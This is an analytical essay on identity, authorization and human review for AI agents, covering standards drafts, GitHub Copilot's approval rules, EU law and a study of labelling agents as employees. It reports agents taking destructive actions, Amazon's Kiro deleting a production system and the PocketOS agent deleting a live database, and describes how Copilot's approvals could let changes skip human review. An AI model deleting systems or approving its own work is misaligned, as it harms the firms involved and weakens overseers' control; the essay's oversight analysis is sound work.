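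Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not yet satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with worked examples. For now, a firm that sets up an invoice agent has principles to follow but no finished guide. NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use instead of "AI".

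The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals. One of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), argues that an agent is a workload, the industry's general term for a running program, and that existing standards can mostly handle it. Kasselman, Lombardo and their colleagues work for companies that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. Under their proposal, every agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as its identity exists. The credentials that prove the identity are short-lived, and the language model must never have access to them.

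Keeping an agent's name stable while frequently replacing its credentials is a good solution to a problem that other proposals leave open. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends that the identity be short-lived and tied to facts that other systems can check, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. This would reveal whether someone had altered the agent. But if the invoice agent received a new name every morning, an auditor who examined the duplicate six months later would need a list of the names each agent had used and when.

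The proposals also differ on where to put the agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues put it in "client_id", the field that identifies the program that obtained the token, and leave the user in "sub". A payment system that looks for agents only in "act" would miss the agent and record its payments as the clerk's. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across token types or to indicate what kind of entity it is. In one of the RFC's examples the actor is "admin@example.com", which could be a person or a program. Similarly, if the firm called its agent Alex, a reader of the log might assume Alex was a colleague.

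None of these proposals is a finished standard. An IETF working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, but a successor had replaced it by September. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November. Another proposal, the IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), would combine several OAuth extensions, including one for delegation through a series of agents.

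Sellers of directories, the databases in which firms keep their login accounts, have not waited for the standards. Microsoft's directory, Entra, has a type of identity for agents, separate from those for users and applications. A firm can pair an agent's identity with a user account when the agent needs something that accepts only users, such as a mailbox. An agent that works on behalf of a user has delegated authority, while one that works as an application has something like a service account.

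Organisations have practical reasons to keep agents separate from users. If the directory stores the invoice agent as an ordinary user, the agent can open any folder that the firm shares with every user account. The case for separating agents from applications is weaker, because both are programs and an application can also have its own name and permissions.

### Does every agent need its own identity?

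There are three arguments for giving every agent its own identity: it makes clear who did what, it lets the firm stop one agent without stopping anything else, and it allows narrower permissions. These arguments are convincing when the alternative is a borrowed login or a shared account, but much less so when it is a dedicated service account, such as one that only the invoice agent uses.

| | Borrowed login | Shared service account | Dedicated service account | Own identity, acting for the clerk |
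|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the log? | The clerk | An account that several programs use | The agent | The agent and the clerk |
| Who else is affected if the firm switches it off? | The clerk | The other programs | Nobody | Nobody |
| What may the agent do? | Anything the clerk may do | Anything that any of the programs needs to do | Whatever it needs to do for all the people it serves | Only what both the agent and the clerk may do, if the system checks both |

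For the payments that the agent makes on its own each day, a dedicated service account works as well as the arrangement in the last column. The firm set the rules for these payments and no particular clerk asked for them, so naming a clerk in the token would be misleading. Kasselman and colleagues allow for this case by letting an agent that acts for itself obtain a token as programs have long done, but with a short-lived credential instead of a permanent key.

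The service account does worse when the agent works for many people with different rights. Suppose 30 employees use the invoice agent, but only two are allowed to see what the firm pays its lawyers. The service account needs access to the lawyers' invoices to serve those two, so another employee might get the figures by asking the agent. With a delegated token, the accounting system can check the employee's rights as well as the agent's and refuse the request. Kasselman and colleagues require systems to use both identities in such decisions.

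Delegation also helps to enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares work may not approve it. Payment software can apply this rule by comparing account names. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to prepare a payment and then approves it himself. If the agent uses a service account, the payment passes the check because the two names differ, even though the clerk both requested and approved it. A delegated token still contains the clerk's name, so the software can compare it with the approver's. The firm may need to change the software to do this, since a check that compares only the actor's name with the approver's would also miss the match.

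A separate identity makes it easier to stop an agent and limit its access, but these benefits are easy to overstate. Under the RFC, cancelling a token does not automatically cancel the tokens that a program has already obtained in exchange for it. Its examples include one token that lasts a minute and others that last an hour. The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in nine seconds, so even a minute might be too long when an agent is doing damage. A separate identity also allows narrower permissions but does not guarantee them, because an administrator in a hurry can give the invoice agent's new identity the same broad access as the clerk.

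The strongest objection to giving every agent an identity is the number of identities it would create. Suppose a firm has 30 agents, and each creates ten sub-agents every working day. That makes 300 new identities a day and about 75,000 a year. Someone has to decide what each one may do and remove it when its work is finished. An identity that nobody removes may keep its access, like the one the cloud-cost agent left behind in Dern's imagined case.

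Software can do part of this work. Booth and colleagues list an existing standard, SCIM, that automates creating and deleting accounts across systems, and short-lived credentials expire even if everyone forgets them. But the firm would still need 75,000 people to be attentive owners. It could reduce the number of owners needed by giving identities only to agents that act on other systems, which leaves out drafting assistants and sub-agents that only return text.

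So the claim is too broad if it means every agent needs a new directory entry. A better rule is that any agent that changes something in another system should do so under a name that nothing else uses, and the record should name any person it acted for. A dedicated service account meets the first requirement. To meet the second, the firm needs delegation or some other reliable way to record the person.

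An agent that follows this rule can still pay the duplicate without anyone examining it. The delegated token allows the payment, and the payment system accepts it. The system correctly records both names, but identifying who acted does not by itself trigger a review.

The standards come closest to review where they let an authorization server ask for confirmation. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a server that classifies the requested access as too sensitive can send a message to the user's phone and wait for an answer. The agent may not treat a click in its own window as sufficient confirmation. But the message goes to the user, here the clerk, and not to the manager who signs the payment run. The clerk is asked whether the agent may have access, and can say yes without opening the invoice.

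If the firm wants the manager to review the agent's larger payments, it could program the payment system to hold any payment above $1,000 whose actor is invoice-agent until she has opened and accepted the invoice. This rule works only if the system can distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's, which is a good reason to give the agent its own identity. The firm still has to write the rule and give the manager time to read the invoices.

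## What each classification does to review

If a director asks whether anyone reviewed the invoice agent's work, the answer can be yes for three different reasons. The IT department may have tested and approved the agent before it paid anything. Someone may have opened that particular invoice and agreed to pay it. Or a colleague may have looked through a few of last week's payments to see how well the agent was working. Only the person who opened the invoice reviewed it in the strict sense, because only she could still refuse the payment. Approval before use and sampling afterwards are both useful, but they catch different errors.

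Approval before use catches faults built into the system. A tester might notice that the agent never compares an invoice with earlier ones, but she cannot catch a particular duplicate that has not arrived yet.

Sampling is poor at catching single errors but good at showing that something has broken. Suppose the firm samples one payment in fifty, or eight a day, and the agent gets 1% of its payments wrong, or four a day. Even if the reviewer recognises every error in her sample, she will find one on only about one day in thirteen. She would very probably miss the $4,800 duplicate, and even if she caught it, the money would already have gone. But if the agent suddenly starts to get 10% of its payments wrong, she has a better than even chance of seeing an error the same day.

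| Classification | Before use | Each output | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The firm approves a purchase | The user checks it before adopting it, and colleagues check it as her work | Whatever sampling the firm does of her work |
| Integration | The firm approves a connection and its limits | Nobody checks it | Someone samples the data or compares totals |
| Background workflow | The firm approves a process | Nobody checks it | Someone samples the results |
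| Participant | The firm approves the agent's access | A person accepts, changes or rejects it | Someone samples the accepted work, which also tests the reviewers |

If an agent is classified as an integration or a background workflow, its safety depends entirely on how well the firm tested it and how soon somebody would notice a change. Classifying it as a participant adds a step in which a person reviews its work as someone else's, but this often isn't the safest choice because of a rule about who may do the review.

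### One person or two

Separation of duties keeps people from approving their own work, both to catch mistakes and to prevent fraud. A second person may notice a mistake that the first has stopped seeing, and a dishonest clerk cannot pay a relative's company unless the manager colludes or fails to check.

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to prepare a $7,000 payment. The classification determines who may approve it.

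| | The agent is a tool | The agent is a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Author in the record | The clerk | The agent |
| Who may approve | Anyone except the clerk | Anyone, including the clerk |
| People who must look at the payment | Two | One |

The clerk who made the request can usefully review the agent's work before approving the payment. He did not match the invoice to the order himself, so he can check the matching independently. If the agent has misread a total, he is in a position to catch it. But he is badly placed to notice a mistake in his own request. If he named the wrong supplier, the agent's memo will repeat the error. His check also gives no protection against his own fraud, because he would be approving a false payment that he requested.

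Participant status can therefore weaken review. When a firm stops calling its agent a tool and gives it its own identity, this can improve the records but reduce the number of people who look at a payment from two to one, without anyone breaking the rule.

The firm can fix this by counting the person who asked for the work as a preparer, whoever the record names as author. Payment software can enforce this rule if the agent uses a delegated token. When the agent starts automatically because an invoice has arrived, nobody asked for the work, so the clerk may review the memo. The agent's owner is a harder case. If he can change its instructions, he could tell it to favour a company he controls, so someone else should approve its larger payments.

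### GitHub's rule for its coding agent

GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, has adopted nearly the same rule. Programmers propose a change in a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the project. A project can require a certain number of approvals before the merge. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can carry out a task and submit the result as its own pull request, so it appears in the record as a participant.

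GitHub names Copilot as the author of a pull request that Copilot creates, but treats the person who requested it as an author too when counting approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, as of September 2026, your approval of a Copilot pull request does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it. An older version stated more clearly that this applied to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, who could approve it but needed someone else to approve it too. During the agent's public preview, GitHub did not let the requester approve it at all.

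This is a good rule, and other firms could copy it. A company that builds its own coding agent and gives it an account would have to add the rule itself. The rule helps only projects that require approvals.

Copilot also reviews code, and in September GitHub began letting administrators count its approval towards the number required for a merge (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default and in public preview. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new changes to the pull request cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human reviewer's. With the setting on, an engineer in a project that requires one approval could write a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without another person looking at it.

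A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. An administrator who turns on approvals should therefore check whether Copilot's approval counts towards the number required on pull requests that Copilot wrote. If it does, Copilot could supply an approval that the person who asked for the change could not give.

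### The Kiro outage

In principle, a firm can avoid this problem by classifying the agent as a tool, because the engineer is then the author and a colleague has to approve her change. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests how this approach can also fail.

According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of them said that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agent, Amazon's own coding tool Kiro, chose to delete the system and rebuild it.

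In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. In this incident and another that the article describes, the engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although this was normally required.

In a rebuttal published the next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role whose access permissions had been set up wrongly. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had also told the Financial Times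 that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson told Reuters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about how the December event happened. AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders cannot check what the engineer asked Kiro to do or what he saw before it acted. But Amazon says the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. This suggests that, as the employees said, such access had not required peer review before.

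Amazon may well be right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand. If so, the change needed a second approval whether a person or an agent made it. A firm that classifies an agent as a tool can be expected to call such an incident "user error". That classification makes the engineer responsible for the deletion, but a colleague reviews it beforehand only if the firm's rules require review for that particular action.

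### When review is worth its cost

A firm that reacts to such an incident by requiring a person to approve everything will soon have too few reviewers. Suppose a proper check of an invoice takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to search for earlier invoices from the same supplier. Checking all 400 would take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half people. A manager checking them alone in eight hours would have 72 seconds for each.

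Reviewing an invoice is worth the cost if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the invoice contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent.

In an invented example, the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, a reviewer catches 40% of the errors, and each review costs $3 (three minutes of staff time at $60 an hour). Review is worth its cost when 0.01 × 0.40 × L exceeds $3, where L is the possible loss, which means a loss above $750. If an error could lose the whole amount of the invoice, reviewing a $4,800 invoice prevents an expected loss of $19.20, well above the cost of the review, while reviewing a $300 invoice prevents an expected loss of only $1.20.

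The threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Review pays for invoices above |
|---|---|
| The original figures | $750 |
| A second reviewer independently checks what the first has passed | $1,250 |
| An automatic check has already removed three-quarters of the errors | $3,000 |
| A tired reviewer catches only one error in ten | $3,000 |
| The firm recovers 80% of any money it pays by mistake | $3,750 |

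The threshold for a second reviewer is higher because she can catch only what the first one missed. She finds 40% of the remaining 60% of errors, or 24% of the total. This figure helps estimate the value of separation of duties, at least for honest mistakes. It assumes that she reviews the work independently, but a manager who knows that a careful clerk has already read the memo may not do so.

The invoice firm's $5,000 limit is much too high on the original figures, because it exempts payments between $750 and $5,000 that would be worth the cost of reviewing. The limit is easier to defend if suppliers usually return duplicate payments, but the $4,800 duplicate was large enough to justify review under every set of assumptions in the table.

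The firm can gain more by reviewing only the larger invoices. Suppose 100 of the 400 are above $750 and average $4,000, while the other 300 average $250. With the original figures, reviewing all 400 costs $1,200 a day and prevents expected losses of $1,900, a net gain of $700. Reviewing only the 100 larger ones costs $300 and prevents $1,600, a net gain of $1,300. The second gain is larger because the 300 small reviews cost $900 and prevent losses of only $300. The real difference is probably greater, since someone who reads 100 invoices is likely to read each of them better than someone who reads 400.

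The hardest part of using the formula is finding the inputs. A firm can estimate p by sampling. To estimate d, it can mix invoices with known errors in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. It has to repeat this test from time to time, because d depends on workload and perhaps on whether people call the agent a tool or a colleague.

Other losses are hard to quantify. If the agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, L includes the customer's trust and possibly a fine. A firm that one bad payment could bankrupt should review large payments even when the average saving is below the cost. The formula also does not account for people who know the threshold and keep their invoices just under it, which is a good reason to sample the smaller payments at random.

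### A company where code outgrew its reviewers

If a firm doesn't decide which work can skip review, the decision tends to be made by default as work piles up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit engineers' use of the AI tools.

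The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's monthly output changed after that developer began using the tools, and compared this with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose use stayed the same. Developers chose when to start, so this was not a randomised experiment. The figures on review simply describe what happened across the whole company.

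The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | At first | Later |
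|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so the reviewers did not simply become lazy. Late in the study, the company also began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

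A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have clicked the button to clear a queue. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month, as before, but their silent approvals doubled. It seems more likely that reviewers were running short of time than that the code suddenly needed less discussion, though the figures cannot prove it.

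Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a repair than with a new feature. A defender of automated review could reasonably say that the missing human reviews had been catching little, but He and colleagues are more cautious. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and point out that such measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. A security hole could go unnoticed for years, so L could be large without the company having any sign of it in April 2026.

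Where people still reviewed changes, review also became slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The labelled pull requests may contain different kinds of changes, so AI may not have caused the delay. A firm should still include the cost of the delay in c, along with the reviewer's wages.

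These results come from one unusually enthusiastic company, and He and colleagues regard the gain in output as an upper bound rather than an industry average. They advise setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which pull requests don't need a human reviewer.

### Singapore's tiers

Singapore's government launched guidance on how to make such decisions for agents at Davos in January 2026, as announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions and payments above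 a set amount, and regular checks that the approval still works.

The framework's most detailed case on this point is Dayos, a company that sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. In the formula, severity and reversibility determine L, while the feasibility of review mostly corresponds to c.

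| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer checks a selection biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | The agent does not touch them |

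In the lowest tier, the agent is close to a background workflow that users start, and in the middle tier it is a participant. The highest tier shows that a firm can also decide not to use an agent for some tasks.

The lowest tier has a weakness, however. The employee who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, with no engineer involved. That is fine for a new password, but with an access request the employee is confirming that she should see what she asked to see, unless Dayos has rules that limit what the agent may grant. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but if an administrator withdraws access two weeks later, the employee still knows what she has read. An access request also sounds much like a change to permissions, which is in the highest tier, so the tier can depend on how someone words the ticket.

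CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asks for approval far more often. By default it needs a person's permission to edit files, run commands, make network requests or use external tools, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Users can approve some commands in advance, but CodeBuddy still asks about suspicious ones. It also explains complicated commands in plain English, which should raise d, since an engineer is unlikely to catch an error in a command she does not understand. But the actions that need permission cover almost everything a coding agent does. If an engineer has to approve 200 actions in an afternoon, she will probably stop reading them, or approve so many in advance that she sees very few.

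Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the same objection to constant approval. They argue that attention should go to the moment before an action that is consequential, hard to reverse, or affects someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. A request for approval that appears after a payment "records consent too late". Of the 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources they examined, only 6 clearly described where approval checkpoints come in. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a product may have checkpoints that its maker has not described.

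A reasonable set of tiers for the invoice firm would add random sampling of small payments and have the manager review larger ones before the money leaves. She should also review every change to a supplier's bank details. A criminal who gets a false account number into the system can collect every later payment to that supplier, so the possible loss is much greater than the next invoice.

### When the law looks past the signature

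Tiers work only if the people in them examine what they approve. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Those figures would show if a manager approved 300 memos in ten minutes and never refused one. In some cases, such approval also doesn't count under European law.

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule merely by having an employee sign each decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

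The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for more information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers a loan when their score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

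The Court was partly concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it would have no duties to her under the rules on automated decisions.

The judgment does not make every approval of an agent's advice worthless, and it sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, but its reasoning could easily apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for a manager who rejects everyone below a certain line. Even if the firm calls the agent a tool and records that the manager made each rejection, a court could still find that the ranking decided the outcome. The invoice agent is mostly outside these rules because the rules protect individuals, and most of the suppliers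 it deals with are companies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used for hiring and for judging whether people are creditworthy. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

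These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a law that entered into force that July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions has applied since 2018.

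Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. This allows for tiers of review, and a person does not have to examine every output. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both must be human, so an agent could not count as one of them, even if it had its own name in the record.

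## What the label does to the people who review

Managers may check a draft more carefully when they think of it as their own work than when they think they are supervising somebody else's. If so, what a firm calls its agent affects how many errors get through, even if the software stays the same. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on managers in finance and human resources (HR). Wiles works at Boston University and her co-authors at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the consulting firm BCG. The paper is a draft dated 13 March 2026 and marked preliminary.

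The label in the study is "AI employee", which goes further than participant status. The study's example is an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which does nearly the same job as the invoice agent but also has a job title, a place on the finance team's chart and a monthly performance review. These additions might change how the manager handles the memo, even though the software still processes invoices in the same way.

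### How common the label is

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives recruited through a firm that supplies business experts for research. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a chart of who does what work. These are shares of managers, not companies, and the sample leans towards people at large firms.

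Many companies use more than one label. Of the managers whose companies had agents on a chart, 51% said their company presents AI as a teammate, and 76% said it presents AI as a tool. These managers were also somewhat more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, against 59% of the others), but the experiment that followed gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Identical documents with three stated authors

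About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers checked budgets and HR managers checked job descriptions. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but a random draw decided what they read about the author. The finance versions differed like this:

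| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the budgets? | The manager, using an AI tool | ALEX-3, "your AI employee" | Alex, "your employee" |
| How long has the manager worked with it or him? | She started using it recently | Six months | Six months |
| Where does the author stand in the firm? | Nowhere | Reports to the manager and appears on the organisation chart | Reports to the manager and appears on the organisation chart |

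The main measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager caught. Precision is the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and she flags 12 passages, of which 8 are really wrong. Her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and her precision is 8/12, or about 0.67. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

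which comes to 0.50 here. A manager who flags every line has perfect recall but poor precision, and one who flags a single obvious mistake has the reverse. Neither gets a good F1 score. For a firm that wants to stop bad payments, recall matters more, because it is the d in the formula for when review is worth its cost.

Wiles and colleagues also asked the manager whether she wanted someone else to review the documents again, and had her divide 100 points of accountability among herself, her team, the AI system and the company's leadership.

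Across all participants, the label made almost no difference. Managers who read about ALEX-3 scored about the same as those who read about a tool, and an average drop of more than about four points in F1 is unlikely given the margin of error. The ALEX-3 group assigned the AI system three more points of accountability, but that difference is only weakly significant. A report of this experiment should begin with this result because it is the one based on all participants.

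The results look different for managers whose own companies already had agents on a chart.

| Outcome | Tool label, all managers | Change with "AI employee" | Tool label, agents on chart | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | almost none | 0.44 | down 0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | almost none | 0.37 | down 0.07 |
| Precision | 0.70 | down 0.03 | 0.70 | down 0.08 |
| Asked for a second review when this could cost them | 46% | up 3 points | 50% | up 22 points |
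| Accountability given to oneself | 59 | down 2 | 51 | down 9 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 14 | up 3 | 19 | up 8 |

At these companies, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who thought they had used a tool. If the invoice firm's other figures stayed the same, the lower rate would raise the smallest invoice worth reviewing from about $810 to $1,000.

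All the groups reviewed the documents, so the experiment compares labels and does not measure what happens without review. Even with the tool label, managers missed more than half the errors, so a firm that only renamed its agent would still have a reviewer who misses most of them.

### Why the label might matter

Wiles and colleagues attribute the drop to accountability. People check more carefully when they expect others to judge them for the result. A manager who writes a draft with a tool is its author, so any mistake in it is hers. If an employee wrote the draft, the manager is supervising, and the mistake seems to belong mainly to the employee. Wiles told HRD, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that someone who starts calling a spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe that Steve made the mistake. Krass reports a similar case in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*,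 an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. A manager interviewed for the research said that when something goes wrong at a company whose agent is called Kevin, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

Managers who saw ALEX-3 labelled an AI employee felt no surer about signing off the documents, whether or not their company had agents on its organisation chart. If the label had made them trust ALEX-3 to do better work, they would probably have felt surer. HRD's article contains a version of this trust explanation, that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. The result counts in favour of the accountability explanation instead, although one question about confidence is a crude test.

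Wiles and colleagues think this happens only where agents are already on organisation charts because the label has to be believable. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on a chart reads "your AI employee" as just a phrase in an experiment, while one whose company already lists agents that way recognises a familiar arrangement and knows how her colleagues treat an agent's mistakes.

### How far to trust the subgroup

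This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a small subgroup whose size the draft does not give. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, as in the survey, it had about 187 people, or a little over 60 per label. The comparison between "tool" and "AI employee" would then depend on about 125 people, and fewer for F1, because 100 of the 813 have no F1 score.

Wiles and colleagues estimate that the AI employee label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse at companies that list agents on their organisation charts than at other companies. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 1 point to 16. The matching difference for requests for a second review, 25 points, is much more certain. Among the headline results, the evidence is weakest for the differences in accountability, which are significant only at the 10% level. If the label worked the same way at both kinds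 of company, chance would produce gaps this large up to one time in ten.

The draft's main tables compare the two kinds of company on 24 outcomes. Four of the comparisons pass the usual 5% test, where chance alone would produce about one. This is some evidence, but weaker than four separate findings, because the outcomes overlap. Recall is part of F1, and another of the four measures how well the requests for a second review matched performance, so it overlaps with the requests themselves.

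Researchers can guard against chance findings in subgroups by naming the subgroups before they collect data. The trial's registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the planned outcomes but mentions neither company charts nor accountability. Both may be in the full analysis plan, which is available only on request. The draft describes the comparison by company chart as its main subgroup analysis, but until the plan is public, outsiders can't tell whether the team chose this subgroup before or after it saw the results.

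The draft says the experiment began on 9 January 2025, but the year is almost certainly a misprint. The registry lists the experiment as running from 9 to 16 January 2026, and the university's ethics board approved it in December 2025. If the draft's date were right, the team would have registered the experiment a year after running it, and the registration would be worth very little.

Even if the subgroup result is real, it does not show that putting an agent on a chart makes managers careless. The study randomly assigned the label each manager read, but not whether their company had agents on its chart. Managers at companies that did were less senior on average, and 71% had a boss who encouraged them to use AI, compared with 53% elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could produce the same pattern, and none did, but they do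 not report that check for seniority or encouragement from a boss. So a firm cannot count on better review if it takes its agent off the chart.

The versions differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the manager drafted the budgets herself with software she had only recently started to use, whereas ALEX-3 had a name, a boss and six months on the team. A manager might reasonably check new software more closely than an assistant that has been on the team for six months. The human Alex had also been there for six months and caused no similar drop, so time on the team is a less likely explanation. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effect of the name or the reporting line.

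The results for the human label add less than they seem to. Wiles and colleagues repeat their analysis with the human employee as the point of comparison and get the same 8.4 points, with the same margin of error. The match was guaranteed, because both analyses use the same statistical model with a different baseline group. Separate estimates do suggest that managers in the subgroup did better with the human label than with either of the others. Krass goes further, writing that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work. But across all 813 managers, the human label made no difference to F1.

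### Passing the work on, or asking for help

The largest effect in the subgroup was on requests for a second review, and it can be interpreted more charitably than it usually is. Wiles told HRD that managers were "kicking it down the road". A Japanese press report, HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, says the researchers call this the "hot potato effect", after the children's game in which nobody wants to be left holding the object.

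When requesting a second review carried no penalty, nearly everyone requested one. Wiles and colleagues therefore offered the choice again with tickets at stake. A manager who requested a second review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, her tickets didn't change.

Under these rules, most managers should probably have asked for another review, since on average they caught about 41% of the errors. With the tool label, fewer than half asked. At companies with agents on their organisation charts, the AI employee label moved managers towards the better choice, whatever their motive. Their requests matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often than with the tool label.

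Whether this makes up for their weaker checking depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 100 errors and the second reviewer catches 37% of those that reach her, as managers in the subgroup did with the tool label.

| | Tool label | AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first reviewer catches | 37 | 30 |
| Errors left | 63 | 70 |
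| Share of documents sent for a second review | 50% | 72% |
| Errors the second reviewer catches | 12 | 19 |
| Total | 49 | 49 |

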